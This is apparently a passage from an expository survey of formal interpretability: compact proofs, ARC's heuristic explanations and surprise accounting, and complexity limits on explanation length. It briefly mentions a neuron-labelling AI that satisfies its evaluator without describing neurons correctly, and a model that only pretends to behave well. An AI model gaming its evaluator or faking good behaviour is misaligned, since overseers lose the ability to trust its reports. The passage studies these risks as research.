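Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors stay small. In the interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), Gross, the lead researcher, described attempts to remove the noise by training networks further. Another option is to replace the proof with an estimate that treats the errors as random, as heuristic explanations do.

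### Proof length as a grade for explanations

Gross told Filan that the project began as a search for proofs but became mainly a way to grade explanations. An AI system that labels neurons may learn to satisfy the evaluator without describing the neurons correctly. It can't cheat a proof checker this way, because a bound is valid however it was found. The grade also combines faithfulness and compactness, since a good explanation should lead to a tight bound and a short proof. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend compact proofs for this reason, and note that the method can evaluate mechanistic explanations from any source.

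Researchers can also use proofs to compare rival explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that learn to combine the elements of a group, such as the rotations and reflections of a shape. Doing one of these after another always has the same effect as a single rotation or reflection. According to an earlier explanation, neurons give the same response to every element of certain subsets, called cosets. A newer explanation is based on ways of writing the elements as matrices. For one network, the proof based on the newer explanation guaranteed 100% accuracy, while the proof based on cosets gave a lower bound of 0%. The newer explanation gave useful bounds for most but not all of the trained networks.

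A bound of 0% does not show that an explanation is false, because the fault may lie in the proof. Gross and colleagues used a mathematical trick that shows how much the proof can matter. Suppose a network's lead is the sum of 10y and 10 − 10y, where y is 0 or 1. The sum is always 10. A proof that finds the minimum of each term separately gets 0 + 0 = 0, since it lets y be 0 in one term and 1 in the other. Moving the part that depends on y from one term to the other before taking the minimum gives the correct answer, 10. On Max-of-K, leaving out this trick lowered the average bound from 70% to 35%, with about the same number of operations. Knowledge of the network suggested where to apply the trick, but someone with the same knowledge and less mathematical skill would have proved a bound only half as high for the same explanation.

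Gross measures the length of a proof by the time needed to check it, not the time needed to find it. Training a sparse autoencoder therefore does not add to the length, even if its results appear in the proof. A compact proof compresses the work of running the network on all its inputs, not the network itself, so an explanation with more parameters than the network can still shorten the proof if only a few of them matter for each input.

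A short proof may therefore not be a short explanation for a human reader. A short proof of a tight bound is good evidence that someone has found real structure in the network, but failing to find such a proof is weak evidence against an explanation.

### The gap to large language models

Max-of-K networks have no MLPs, which contain most of the non-linear steps in a language model. Gross told Filan that non-linear steps seem to be the hardest parts to compress. The Max-of-K task also has one correct answer for every input, whereas nobody has a formula for whether a language model's reply is helpful. One can instead prove a bound on how well the model predicts the next token over a fixed collection of texts.

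Gross outlined such a proof based on a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of all layers at once. The proof first computes how well the model would do if the crosscoder described it perfectly, then puts an upper limit on the error by checking how each pair of features interacts. This takes roughly as much compute as running the model n² times, where n is the number of features. With 30 million features, as in the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, that would be about 10¹⁵ runs. In 2025, Gross nevertheless saw no fundamental obstacle to larger proofs.

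More recent work has proved narrower claims about parts of language models. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined two attention heads in GPT-2 that earlier researchers had described as finding repeated words. They tried to prove that each head's main target stays the same when the numbers representing the input change by up to 0.0005. They succeeded on all 60 test sentences for one head but on only one sentence for the other, a difference that the attention patterns alone would not have revealed. By their estimate, even changes two to four times as large as 0.0005 are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the proofs don't cover a sentence in which a single word has changed.

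*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) uses a verifier to bound how far sparse autoencoders and transcoders can depart from GPT-2 when words in a sentence are replaced by synonyms. The bounds were loose, especially in later layers. This was only partly because the verifier overestimates error, since attacks that searched for bad cases also found large errors in those layers. Training one autoencoder with verification in mind reduced its proven maximum error by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features were certain to remain among the strongest. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, because replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction 21% of the time.

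These results apply to one layer at a time. For each layer, Ladner and Althoff estimate the range of incoming activations from examples, and the proof holds only within that range. To combine the layer proofs into a proof about the whole model, they would need to show that each layer's outputs stay within the range assumed for the next. The ranges are still too small for that, by a factor of about five at one layer of GPT-2.

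### A correct proof and a theorem worth having

*BlockCert* (2025) concerns an approximation of a language model that is assembled block by block. It proves that the approximation's total error is at most

Σᵢ εᵢ · Lᵢ₊₁ · Lᵢ₊₂ · … · Lₙ

Here εᵢ is the error in block i, n is the last block, and each L is the largest factor by which a block can magnify a difference in its input. The proof is correct and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. But for TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the values of ε come from measurements on sample prompts, and nobody can yet prove useful values of L. With 20 blocks and an error of 0.01 in each, the bound is 0.2 if no block magnifies differences, but more than 10,000 if every block can double them. The theorem therefore guarantees little about TinyLlama until someone proves its assumptions.

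A theorem can also be true but trivial. "This network's accuracy is at least 0%" is true of every network, and "The output stays the same for every input within a distance r" is trivial if r is zero. Lean would accept proofs of both, because it checks whether a proof establishes the statement as written, not whether the statement expresses what its author meant. A formal explanation therefore still depends on a person to judge whether the statement matches the claim made in prose.

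Machines can now write proofs. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) presents theorems about what attention heads can compute, which the language model GPT-5.6 Sol derived largely on its own. Separate prompts produced the Lean versions, which researchers then edited for legibility. The theorems hold for a type of network, so they don't explain what any particular trained network has learned.

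Machine-written proofs can be correct but useless as explanations. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) note that such proofs can run to thousands of lines, which makes them hard for people to understand, and train a language model to shorten them. However, the length of a Lean proof depends on which form of it is measured. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains that Lean turns the typed text into a complete derivation, called the proof term, and checks that derivation. A few typed lines can stand for a very long derivation because they can rely on a large library of earlier results. Like a program that calls spaCy, the typed text is compact only for a reader who has the library.

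## Heuristic explanations and surprise accounting

A proof about a network has to assume the worst about small errors. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes heuristic explanations, which don't have this requirement. They are mathematical and meant for use by a program, but they estimate a network's behaviour instead of proving anything about it.

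### Between prose and proof

ARC supported the work on compact proofs but considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks in the long run, mainly because a lack of structure is hard to prove. For example, about a tenth of the known decimal digits of π are zeros. When ARC wrote its post, mathematicians had not proved that this continues forever, but they had good reason to expect it, because the digits show no pattern and so each of the ten should turn up equally often.

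A heuristic explanation relies on the same reasoning. It is a best guess that treats the parts of a network as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection, and it can be revised if someone finds more structure. Interpretability researchers already reason this way informally. Suppose an early neuron in an image network detects curves and activates a later curve detector. Proving what the later neuron does would require ruling out a third neuron that cancels the early one's effect. In practice, researchers assume there is no such neuron until someone finds it.

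ARC tried this approach on the Max-of-K networks. Its explanation roughly followed the cubic proof but estimated the errors instead of bounding them, and the resulting estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were. Unlike a proven lower bound, however, an estimate can be higher than the true accuracy.

ARC objects to prose explanations because they depend on human understanding. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) argues that networks contain structures too complex for people to understand fully, so an explanation written for people will only be partial. ARC wants to calculate quantities that may depend on every detail, above all the probability of a rare catastrophic output. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, each has a probability of one in a million, and the network's structure makes them independent. The probability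 of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while estimating the probability of catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸. A person could follow this argument in English, but ARC wants an algorithm that can also use structure too complicated for anyone to describe.

### Estimates that change with the arguments

A proof checker takes a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts or rejects the proof. A heuristic estimator takes a mathematical expression Y and a list of arguments π₁, …, πₘ, and returns a number:

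G(Y | π₁, …, πₘ)

Like the checker, the estimator processes only the arguments it receives. It should also respect proofs, so if an argument proves that Y lies between 3 and 5, the estimate should lie in that range.

ARC illustrates this with a sum of digits. Let Y be the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before calculating any roots, the best guess for each of the 20 digits is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9. Each argument is a calculation of one digit. The sixth digit of √101 is 5 and that of √102 is 4, so the estimate changes as follows:

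G(Y) = 20 × 4.5 = 90

G(Y | √101) = 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5

G(Y | √101, √102) = 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 = 90

Given all 20 calculations, the estimator returns the exact sum, 78. The first guess was off by 12, about as much as one would expect for 20 random digits, although these digits are not random. The estimate is what someone who had done only the given calculations should expect the sum to be.

A good estimator should also be unable to predict its own errors. Given the digit of √101, it should predict that its next estimate will be 90.5 on average, the same as its current one. If it predicted a higher number, its current estimate should already have been higher. ARC has tried to turn this principle into a formal definition that would help identify a good estimator for any expression, but its attempts up to 2024 ran into difficulties even on simple problems.

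### Counting surprise in bits

To grade a heuristic explanation, ARC asks how surprising the network's behaviour still is for someone who has the explanation, and adds the surprise that the explanation itself contains:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so the result of a fair coin toss has one bit. An explanation likewise has one bit of surprise for each fact it relies on that was as likely to be false as true.

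ARC gives the example of a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. In the upper half, four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two gates combine those results, and a seventh gate reduces them to one value. The lower half has the same shape and uses the same eight inputs. A final gate combines the outputs of the two halves. Each gate is an AND or an OR, and any wire leading into a gate may have a NOT, which reverses its value. The circuit outputs TRUE for every combination of inputs, even though the arrangement looks random.

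Without an explanation, each of the 2⁸ = 256 outputs could just as well have been FALSE, which makes 256 bits of surprise.

The final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three times out of four when its inputs are random. Knowing this reduces the surprise of each output from 1 bit to log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits.

The NOTs also follow a pattern. Every wire into a gate in the upper half has a counterpart in the lower half, and the two wires into the final gate form another pair, for a total of 15 pairs. In the eight pairs that come straight from the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT, so the two wires carry opposite values, a correlation of −1. In the other seven pairs, either both wires have a NOT or neither does. If an upper gate and its counterpart have different types, their outputs are opposite too, but if they have the same type, the correlation roughly disappears. If we treat the gate types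 as random, the correlation halves with each of the three layers, and the final gate receives two values with a correlation of −0.125. It outputs FALSE only if both are FALSE, which has a probability of (1 − 0.125)/4 = 0.21875, so the probability of TRUE is now 0.78125.

Finally, wherever the upper half has an AND, the lower half has an OR, and vice versa. This adds seven facts, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the lower half always outputs the opposite of the upper half. One of the two must be TRUE, so the final OR always outputs TRUE.

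| Facts in the explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Final OR gate and NOTs | 1 + 15 = 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Final OR gate, NOTs and gate types | 16 + 7 = 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

The pattern of NOTs adds 15 bits of surprise and removes about 15.1, so it hardly improves the total by itself, but the last step would not work without it.

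A better explanation is unlikely, given how ARC made the circuit. ARC chose the upper half at random, made the lower half its negation and joined the two with an OR. This fixed 23 binary choices that would otherwise have been free: the type of the final gate, the types of the seven lower gates, and one NOT in each of the 15 pairs. ARC calls a behaviour fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the amount of selection that produced the behaviour, whether by a designer or by a training process.

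The 23-bit explanation is a proof, but the best explanation of another circuit may not be. If a circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, for instance, the best explanation would probably treat its outputs as random.

### Compactness and faithfulness without clarity

The surprise of the explanation measures its compactness, and the remaining surprise measures how much of the behaviour it leaves unexplained. These correspond to the length and tightness of a proof, but because both are in bits, they can be added to see whether a more accurate explanation is worth its extra length. Gauderis and colleagues' sum of explanation and corrections has the same form. A lookup table of the circuit's outputs would leave no surprise but would itself take 256 bits, so the 23-bit explanation is much better. If a network has memorised unrelated facts, a table may be the best explanation.

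The count barely reflects how clear an explanation is. A step that would be valid for any network adds no bits, however hard it is to follow. De Morgan's laws add no bits in the circuit example, and neither would a deduction that took an expert a month to understand. The total would also stay the same if someone listed the 23 facts in random order without mentioning that one half negates the other.

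### Disputes about the count

The final OR gate adds one bit of surprise only because ARC considered no gates other than AND and OR. If all 16 possible functions of two true-or-false inputs were equally likely, it would add four bits. ARC calls the set of circuits that might have occurred the reference class. It agrees that its choice was somewhat arbitrary and that this is an obstacle to a formal definition of surprise. It would like to allow explanations that use other reference classes or combine several, but had not solved this problem when it discussed the example after publication. The large drops in the table would remain under most reasonable reference classes, but the gain of 0.08 bits from the pattern of NOTs might not, so small differences in total surprise mean little.

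Some readers have also asked how surprise accounting differs from minimum description length, a principle that selects the model of some data that minimizes the length of the model plus the length of the data given the model. ARC replies that the basic idea is the same but the task is different. Applied to the circuit's 256 outputs, minimum description length would select a much simpler circuit that always outputs TRUE. That circuit summarizes the outputs well but doesn't explain why the original circuit produces them. One could instead apply the principle to the wiring, and the symmetry between the halves would shorten the description, but one would still need an argument connecting the symmetry with the output.

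### Whether anyone can find the explanations

ARC believes that every surprising mathematical fact has a heuristic explanation not much longer than the statement of the fact, and calls this the no-coincidence principle. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), Matolcsi doubts that the principle will lead to explanations of real networks. Matolcsi worked at ARC until January 2025 and left because ARC's plan no longer seemed viable. The Hadamard conjecture is an awkward case for the principle because it is fairly simple to state and most experts believed it, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for it.

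Matolcsi worries mainly about facts that a network has learned from data. GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words occur together in its training text, and nothing inside the network explains why they do. Anyone explaining the network has to take such facts as given. But if they also take "the model behaves well when asked to" as a fact learned from data, their explanation can't reveal a model that only pretends to behave well.

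The search for explanations could also waste computation. A model may encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding a theory that connects them. A search that rewards shorter explanations might use its computing budget to rediscover Newton's theory of gravity before finding anything relevant to safety.

In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi, ARC takes a bolder position and no longer accepts any unexplained facts in a purely computational setting. For example, the rules of chess and the players' programs should be enough to calculate how much losing a queen lowers a program's chances. ARC still allows assumptions about data from the outside world, but prefers the simplest ones that are enough to derive the network's performance. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC also now wants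 a single explanation of the whole network, with about as many parameters as the network, rather than having to decide which behaviours deserve an explanation. It leaves unstructured details for the estimator to handle with computing time.

This is a clearer answer to where to draw the line, but it makes explanations even harder to find, as ARC acknowledges. Cryptography adds a further difficulty, since most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of the finished code would reveal how it works. ARC therefore plans to build the explanation during training, recording structure as it enters the weights, using about as much compute as the training itself. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), written on taking over as executive director, Christiano considers it very likely that good explanations exist, but gives a less than 50% chance that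 finding them is not much harder than training the network.

ARC expects that an explanation could be as large and as incomprehensible as the network itself, and says its approach may not be "interpretability" at all. This is consistent with its goal of estimating risks, for which an accurate number is enough. But a person who wants to know why a network made a decision would need a further explanation in a format they could understand.

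### Tests on random and trained networks

Since 2025, ARC has relied less on counting bits and more on a comparison with random sampling, in which a network is run on random inputs and the results are averaged. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that for every type of network, some estimator, given a suitable explanation, does at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. The estimator must be mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its answer from the network's structure and never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose the known structure of a network with n-bit inputs suggests an average output of 0, but 100 tested inputs all give 1. Sampling would put the average at 1, while a mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2ⁿ until an explanation gave it a reason to expect the same result on other inputs. ARC now usually uses the term "mechanistic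 estimates" instead of "heuristic explanations".

The clearest success so far is with networks that have random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates a statistical summary of each layer's activations from the summary of the layer before. The summary includes averages and covariances, and optionally higher-order statistics that describe how the distribution departs from a bell curve. On networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best methods beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, adding the highest-order statistics tested made the method worse than sampling.

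The advantage was especially large for rare events. The method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error of less than 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require. That many samples would usually not include such an event. But these networks have not learned anything, so their weights contain no special structure to explain.

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) contains small trained networks, which provide a more relevant test. Several are trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The simplest one ARC describes has 10 parameters, takes two numbers as input and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. Its output depends on the difference a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers and the coefficients vary between six regions of the input space. The explanation uses 14 bits for facts about the weights, 4 bits for which coefficient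 is larger in each of four regions, and 22 bits for the coefficients being nearly equal in the other two. With these 40 bits, it predicts the error rate almost exactly, and ARC thinks the total plausibly matches the amount of selection during training.

A network with 32 parameters, which reads three numbers, was already harder. ARC roughly matched sampling and believes that it more or less understands the network. It failed with a network of 432 parameters that reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out what five of its 16 hidden neurons do. One, for example, tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent one. They even used this idea to build a larger network by hand that was 99% accurate. But they could not explain most of the remaining neurons or keep track of the errors in their approximations, so they could not estimate the trained network's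 accuracy as well as sampling does. In most of the work on neuron labels, good descriptions of five neurons would count as a success.

Language models are even further away. The talk *Low probability estimation* summarises earlier experiments on small transformers, in which methods that used the network's internals estimated the probability of rare outputs better than plain sampling did. They did worse than importance sampling, which favours inputs that are more likely to cause the rare output and then corrects for that bias.

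ARC has since made progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last set of weights is trained, and has opened a public contest with the platform AIcrowd to improve the estimates for random networks. But *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of its researchers, says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case in which an estimator needs information about a network's structure. Christiano gives the most ambitious version of the programme about a 10% chance of success before AI systems make the researchers' work obsolete, and thinks that if it is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

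## Can a text be simpler than the network it explains?

ARC expects that a complete explanation of a network could be as large as the network itself. Some researchers argue that this is unavoidable, so any text short enough to read must misdescribe a large network. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model, so nobody would need the model as well. Rudin concludes that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong" somewhere.

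An explanation can fully describe what a network computes and still be shorter than the network, since a network with a billion weights might compute something that can be described on one page. Rudin would say such a network was interpretable all along, but someone who had only the weights would still find the page useful.

An explanation can be incomplete without being wrong. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the first. Such a model gives an answer for every input, so it will get some wrong if it is too simple. But the sentence "this head attends mostly to the first token" describes only one attention head, so it can be both short and true.

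A more careful version of the argument compares lengths:

1. A fully faithful explanation of a network lets a reader recover the network's behaviour on every input.
2. No text from which a reader can recover that behaviour is shorter than the shortest program that produces it.
3. The behaviour of a capable network has no short program.
4. Therefore, no short text is a fully faithful explanation of a capable network.

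Premise 1 is true by definition if "fully faithful" means that nothing is missing. The argument also applies to every format, because a formula or program that captures the whole behaviour is subject to the same minimum length as prose. It is therefore no reason to prefer one format over another.

### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it:

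K(f) = min { |p| : U(p, x) = f(x) for every input x }

Here p is a program, |p| is its length, and U is a universal computer, which can run any program. The same idea applies to strings. A string of a million repetitions of "01" is long but has low complexity, because a one-line loop prints it. Most strings can't be printed by a program much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

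The choice of computer changes the complexity of any function by at most about the length of a simulator. This is because a program for one computer will run on another if we put a simulator of the first computer in front of it. Rao (2025) gives this standard proof in *The Limits of AI Explainability*.

The same reasoning supports premise 2, with a qualification. Suppose a fixed program, the interpreter, can turn a text into the network's behaviour. The interpreter and the text then form a program for that behaviour, so their combined length is at least K(f) bits. But the text alone can be shorter than K(f) by up to the length of the interpreter.

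No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so nobody knows the complexity of GPT-2. Storing its 124 million weights at 16 bits each takes about two billion bits, which gives an approximate upper limit.

### A difference on a single input

Rao's complexity gap theorem states that an explanation g with lower complexity than the network f must differ from it on at least one input. Complexity, written K, is the length of the shortest program that computes a function. To prove the theorem, suppose K(g) < K(f), but f and g agree on every input. The shortest program for g then also computes f, so K(f) ≤ K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

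However, an explanation can be much simpler than a network and differ from it on only one input. Let g be the function `by_formula`, which adds the numbers from 1 to n. Let f do the same except for n = 7, where it returns a fixed number of a million random bits. Any program for f prints that number when given 7, so K(f) is about a million bits, while K(g) is perhaps a few hundred. Yet g would be an excellent explanation of f for anyone who never enters 7.

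Short explanations are often wrong when the behaviour has no pattern. Rao considers functions that give a random yes or no for each of the 2ⁿ inputs of n bits. Rao's calculation supports the claim that, for almost every such function, any explanation up to about 18% as long as the full table of answers is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao's theorem makes this claim for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, which is too strong, because a table with the first three quarters of the answers, and "no" for the rest, is wrong on only about an eighth. For the parts of a network that store unrelated facts, then, a very short explanation would often be wrong if it tried to give every answer.

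### An inequality for language models

Language models give probabilities for many possible outputs instead of a single answer. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved a result that covers them. For every AI system, input x and output y,

−log Q(y | x) + L·|e| + 2 log(L·|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

For a computer that works in bits, the logarithms are to base 2 and the symbols mean the following:

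- Q(y | x) is the probability that the system gives the output y for the input x, so −log Q(y | x) is the surprise of that output in bits.
- e is a completely faithful explanation of how the system responds to x, and |e| is its length in characters.
- L is the largest number of bits that any character takes up, which is 7 for plain English characters.
- C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x.
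- c is a constant that does not depend on the system, the input or the output. It is negative in the proof, which weakens the bound.

An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed interpreter can use it to compute the probability of every output to any desired precision.

The proof constructs a program that outputs y. The explanation provides the probabilities, so a standard code can identify y with about −log Q(y | x) more bits, or about three if y has probability 1/8. The explanation, these extra bits and a decoder together produce y, so their total length can't be less than C(y | x). The term with the second logarithm accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends.

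Suzuki and Wang then average the inequality over the inputs that occur and their correct outputs. The average surprise measures how badly the system performs. If the correct outputs are complex and the system predicts them well, a completely faithful explanation must be long. Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the behaviour that matters for an application. The theorem can also cover mechanism if one defines the output to include the network's activations.

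### When the inequality implies little

The theorem covers only completely faithful explanations, so it does not apply to one that gets every probability right to within 1%. Suzuki and Wang leave such approximations to future work.

The inequality also implies little when outputs are short. A program can contain the output itself, so C(y | x) is never much larger than the length of y. If a network answers only yes or no, even an empty explanation is compatible with the inequality. For a reply of 500 characters, it never requires an explanation much longer than the reply.

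For global explanations, we can get a stronger bound by treating many questions as one long input. Suppose a network has memorised the birth dates of a million people, spread randomly over a century. Each date takes log₂ 36,525 ≈ 15.2 bits, so the list of answers has a complexity of about 15 million bits. Because the network assigns each of these answers a probability close to 1, a completely faithful explanation must supply nearly all of those bits, which takes about 2.2 million characters.

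Another weakness concerns systems that already predict as well as possible. Suppose the task is to produce 1,000 fair coin tosses. The best possible system gives every sequence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so each has a surprise of 1,000 bits. Nearly all the sequences also have a complexity of about 1,000 bits. The surprise alone satisfies the inequality, so the explanation can be as short as "all sequences are equally likely".

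Suzuki and Wang anticipate this objection and reply with an example in which the only correct output is a fixed string with no pattern. A perfect system outputs it with certainty, so the surprise is zero. If the string has 1,000 bits, the explanation has to supply about 1,000 bits.

The reply proves that the inequality can require a long explanation of a perfect system, but not that it does for language models. A lemma in the same paper implies that, on average, the complexity of the right outputs exceeds their unavoidable surprise by at most about the length of the shortest program for the true probabilities. For a system that predicts as well as possible, the required length is therefore large only if the true probabilities have no short description, as with the memorised dates, so the result depends on premise 3.

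### Do capable networks have short programs?

Suzuki and Wang call premise 3 a hypothesis. Their evidence for it is that computers could not generate good text until large language models arrived. This suggests that short programs for the task are hard to find, but one could still exist.

Capability alone doesn't make behaviour complex. A program a few pages long could play chess perfectly by trying every continuation to the end of the game and choosing the alphabetically first of the best moves. No computer could finish running it, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so the behaviour of a network that always chose these moves would have low complexity. A weaker network's behaviour could be more complex, because a faithful explanation would also have to reproduce its mistakes.

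Rudin argues that good predictions don't require complicated models when the data consist of meaningful entries in a table. COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, takes more than 130 factors as input. Three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest about as accurately. The rules show that this task doesn't need a complicated model, but they don't explain COMPAS, because the two could disagree about particular people.

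Premise 3 is more plausible for language models, because they have memorised many names, dates and quotations that no theory could predict. The true minimum must be at least as large as the patternless part of this knowledge and at most about as large as the weights. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a person reading nonstop for a year would take in about four billion bits. At that speed, a model with 7 billion parameters of 8 bits each would take 14 years to read, while the million birth dates would take about 33 hours. Nobody knows where the minimum for a real language model lies between such extremes.

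### What the reader already holds

The constant c depends on the interpreter. In the proof, it includes minus three times the length of the interpreter's program, which hardly matters if that program is a few pages long. But if the interpreter contains all the weights of the network under study, c can be a negative number in the tens or hundreds of billions, and the inequality no longer rules out a one-word explanation. "Zorb", defined earlier as the complete list of GPT-2's weights, would be such an explanation for a reader who has the list.

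A short text can be enough for a reader who already has the network's knowledge. This is an inference from Suzuki and Wang's theorem, not a conclusion they draw themselves. It doesn't contradict them, because they fix the interpreter before considering any particular AI system.

The reconstructor in a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which rebuilds an activation from a text, is a reader of this kind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start it as a copy of the network's layers up to the one under study. A calculation gives an idea of how much it has to contribute. Suppose a model with 7 billion parameters has activations of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each, and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens:

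one activation: 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits

a text of 150 tokens: at most 150 × log₂ 150,000 ≈ 2,580 bits

The text can carry at most 4% as many bits as the activation. The actual share is lower, because most sequences of tokens are gibberish. If fluent prose leaves about eight equally likely choices for each token, the text carries 3 bits per token, or 450 bits in total.

That may still be enough, because the network computed the activation from some input, so its bits are not arbitrary. If the input was 150 tokens long, a reader with a copy of the network could compute all 65,536 bits exactly from a quotation of the input. But the quotation would explain nothing about the activation, and Šekrst and Geld object to this kind of case.

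A reader who tolerates errors needs fewer bits. If the 4,096 numbers varied independently and followed bell curves of equal width, information theory gives the minimum for a given fraction of variance explained (FVE):

bits = (4,096 / 2) · log₂(1 / (1 − FVE))

An FVE of 0.7 would take about 3,560 bits instead of 65,536, and a text of 450 bits could reach at most 0.14. The components of real activations are far from independent, and a trained reconstructor has learned how they vary together, so it can do better with the same text. Human readers have not learned this, so they may understand every word of an NLA's explanation and still be unable to recover anything like the activation. The text is therefore a compact description of the activation for the reconstructor, but not for them.

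### The length of all the labels

Each feature's label is short, but the GPT-2 autoencoders that Boggust and colleagues studied have 24,576 features each. Multiplying that number by the median label length in each format gives a rough total length for one autoencoder's labels. The reading times assume 238 words per minute and 4.6 characters per word, as in Suzuki and Wang's estimate.

| Format | Median label | All 24,576 labels | Reading time |
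|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic regex | 41 characters | 1.01 million characters | 15 hours |
| Short prose | 55 characters | 1.35 million characters | 21 hours |
| Longer prose | 139 characters | 3.42 million characters | 52 hours |

The totals are estimates because they are based on medians rather than means, and the samples behind those medians also included features of another model. GPT-2 has 12 layers, so the labels for one such autoencoder per layer would take 12 times as long to read.

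Replacing prose labels with patterns makes the list 3.4 times shorter if the prose is longer, but only 1.3 times shorter if it is short. Listing only the features that matter for a decision saves far more. If 100 features matter, their labels in longer prose total 13,900 characters, which takes about 13 minutes to read and is less than a seventieth of the length of the full list of patterns.

The full list of labels is much shorter than GPT-2, but only because it leaves out the numbers that connect the labels to the network. Each feature has two directions of 768 numbers, one for when it becomes active and one for what it then adds. One layer's 24,576 features therefore need about 38 million numbers, or 30% of GPT-2's parameter count. The directions for all 12 layers would take up more than three times as much space as the network.

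### Narrower scope and tolerated error

An explanation can be shorter if it covers fewer inputs. Rao proves that the best local explanation of a given length is at least as accurate over its range as the best global explanation of that length is over all inputs. This is because one can always use the global explanation locally.

Rao also claims a much larger saving, with the length of a local explanation growing only with the logarithm of the size of its range. The proof divides the range into small regions and describes a program that finds the right region and returns the network's value there, but it leaves out the bits needed to store those values. Unless the values follow a pattern, the space needed to store them grows with the number of regions, and Rao's own calculation for global explanations includes this space. The saving from a narrower scope therefore depends on how simple the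 network is within that range.

An explanation should state the range of inputs it covers, or readers may apply it where it is false. Notation is better for stating that range exactly, as in "no pixel changes by more than 0.05", but prose is better for ranges that people care about but cannot define precisely, such as "questions about state capitals".

Tolerating some error can also make an explanation shorter. Rudin objects that if an explanation is right 90% of the time, nobody can trust it, because it could be wrong in the case at hand. This objection is serious when nobody knows which 10% is wrong, but weaker if the explanation comes with a list of exceptions or is used only to predict averages.

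How much an explanation can be shortened by allowing some error depends on the network. If a function's inputs lie between 0 and 1, and its output differs between any two points by no more than the distance between them, one can describe it by dividing the input space into equal cells and listing one output for each. By Rao's formula, keeping the error to at most 0.1 takes 5 cells for one input, 64 for two and about 10¹² for ten. Doubling the allowed error reduces the last number to about 10⁹, still far too many to read. But if the function is the average of its ten inputs, one line describes it exactly.

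An explanation's error is easier to specify and measure in formal notation than in prose. Words such as "usually" allow for error without indicating how much, and the error rate measured for a prose explanation depends partly on who reads it in the test.

### Shared knowledge and redundancy

Prose explanations benefit most from what readers already know. For example, the name "Golden Gate Bridge" needs no explanation for readers who know the bridge. A semantic regex relies on the same knowledge when one of its fields contains an English phrase, while a program relies on software libraries. But readers may know different things, so the shortest wording for one reader can mislead another.

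A network may also contain redundancy, so a description of its behaviour can be shorter than its weights without losing anything. For example, reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, does not change the network's behaviour. A layer of GPT-2 has 3,072 MLP neurons, which can be arranged in 3,072! ways, so an explanation can leave out the log₂(3,072!) ≈ 31,000 bits that specify their order. But those neurons' weights take up 75 million bits, so a short explanation would need much more redundancy than this.

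Explanations of attention heads can be shortened more, because many heads have similar patterns. A program can define a rule once and apply it to every head that follows it. Prose can do this too ("the next forty heads do the same"), but notation makes it easier to check that the heads follow the same rule, and exact rules let a machine search for repetition. ARC's surprise accounting gives a better score to explanations shortened in this way. In one example, a symmetry between two halves of a circuit made its explanation much shorter.

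### New words

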